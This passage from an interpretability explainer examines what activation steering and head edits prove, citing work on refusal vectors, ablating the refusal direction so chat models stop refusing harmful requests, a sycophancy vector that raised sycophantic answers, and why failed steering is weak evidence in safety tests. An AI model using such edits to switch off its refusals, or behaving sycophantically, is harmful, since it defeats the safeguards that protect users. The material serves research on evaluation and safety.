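Adding a direction v at every position doesn't depend on the persistence assumption. A refusal vector can work this way even if no state still represents its input token, as long as v has a similar effect in most states. But the edit can't distinguish John from Mary. Steering only the last template token doesn't need persistence either, because the researcher chooses that token for its position just before the answer.

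### What a successful or failed edit proves

As with activation patching, a successful edit shows only that later layers can use what a researcher puts at a position, not that the model normally represents the behaviour there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example from attention heads. An earlier method had made a model more truthful by editing the 16 of its 1,024 heads where probes best distinguished true from false answers. Applying the same simple method to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which made the chosen heads look special.

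Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. These edits often worked as well on random heads as on the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective as fine-tuning, although probes did poorly at all five. The edits applied to every generated token, so this isn't a direct comparison of positions. But an edit at a single position could also insert information that the model doesn't normally store there.

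Successful steering doesn't show that a direction is unique either. Cheng and colleagues found refusal vectors by three methods, and the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet all three vectors worked through largely the same components of the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them, but steering along these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too often.

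Removing a direction is a better test of what a model uses in ordinary runs. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and position, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. This is good evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but it doesn't show at which positions.

An edit can fail because its strength is wrong, because v comes from an unsuitable position, or because it is made too late. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a vector from layer 13 also worked when applied at earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. By then, later positions may already have copied the original information, or the model may have finished using it. An unchanged copy of the information at another position can also hide the edit's effect.

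The effect of steering may also depend on the test. Adding the sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B Chat slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic multiple-choice answers, from 0.63 to 0.60. But the same method raised the average sycophancy rating of the 7B model's free-form answers from 0.58 to 1.26.

These possibilities matter for safety tests. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that failing to elicit a bad behaviour with small internal changes could be a stronger guarantee of safety. But in Wang and Veitch's experiment, a test that used only the simple edits on the random heads would have missed behaviour that the trained edits elicited. Failure with one difference-of-means vector at one position is therefore weak evidence that a model can't produce a behaviour. A developer who relies on failed steering needs to search over positions, layers and strengths, and to train the vectors for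 the behaviour in question.
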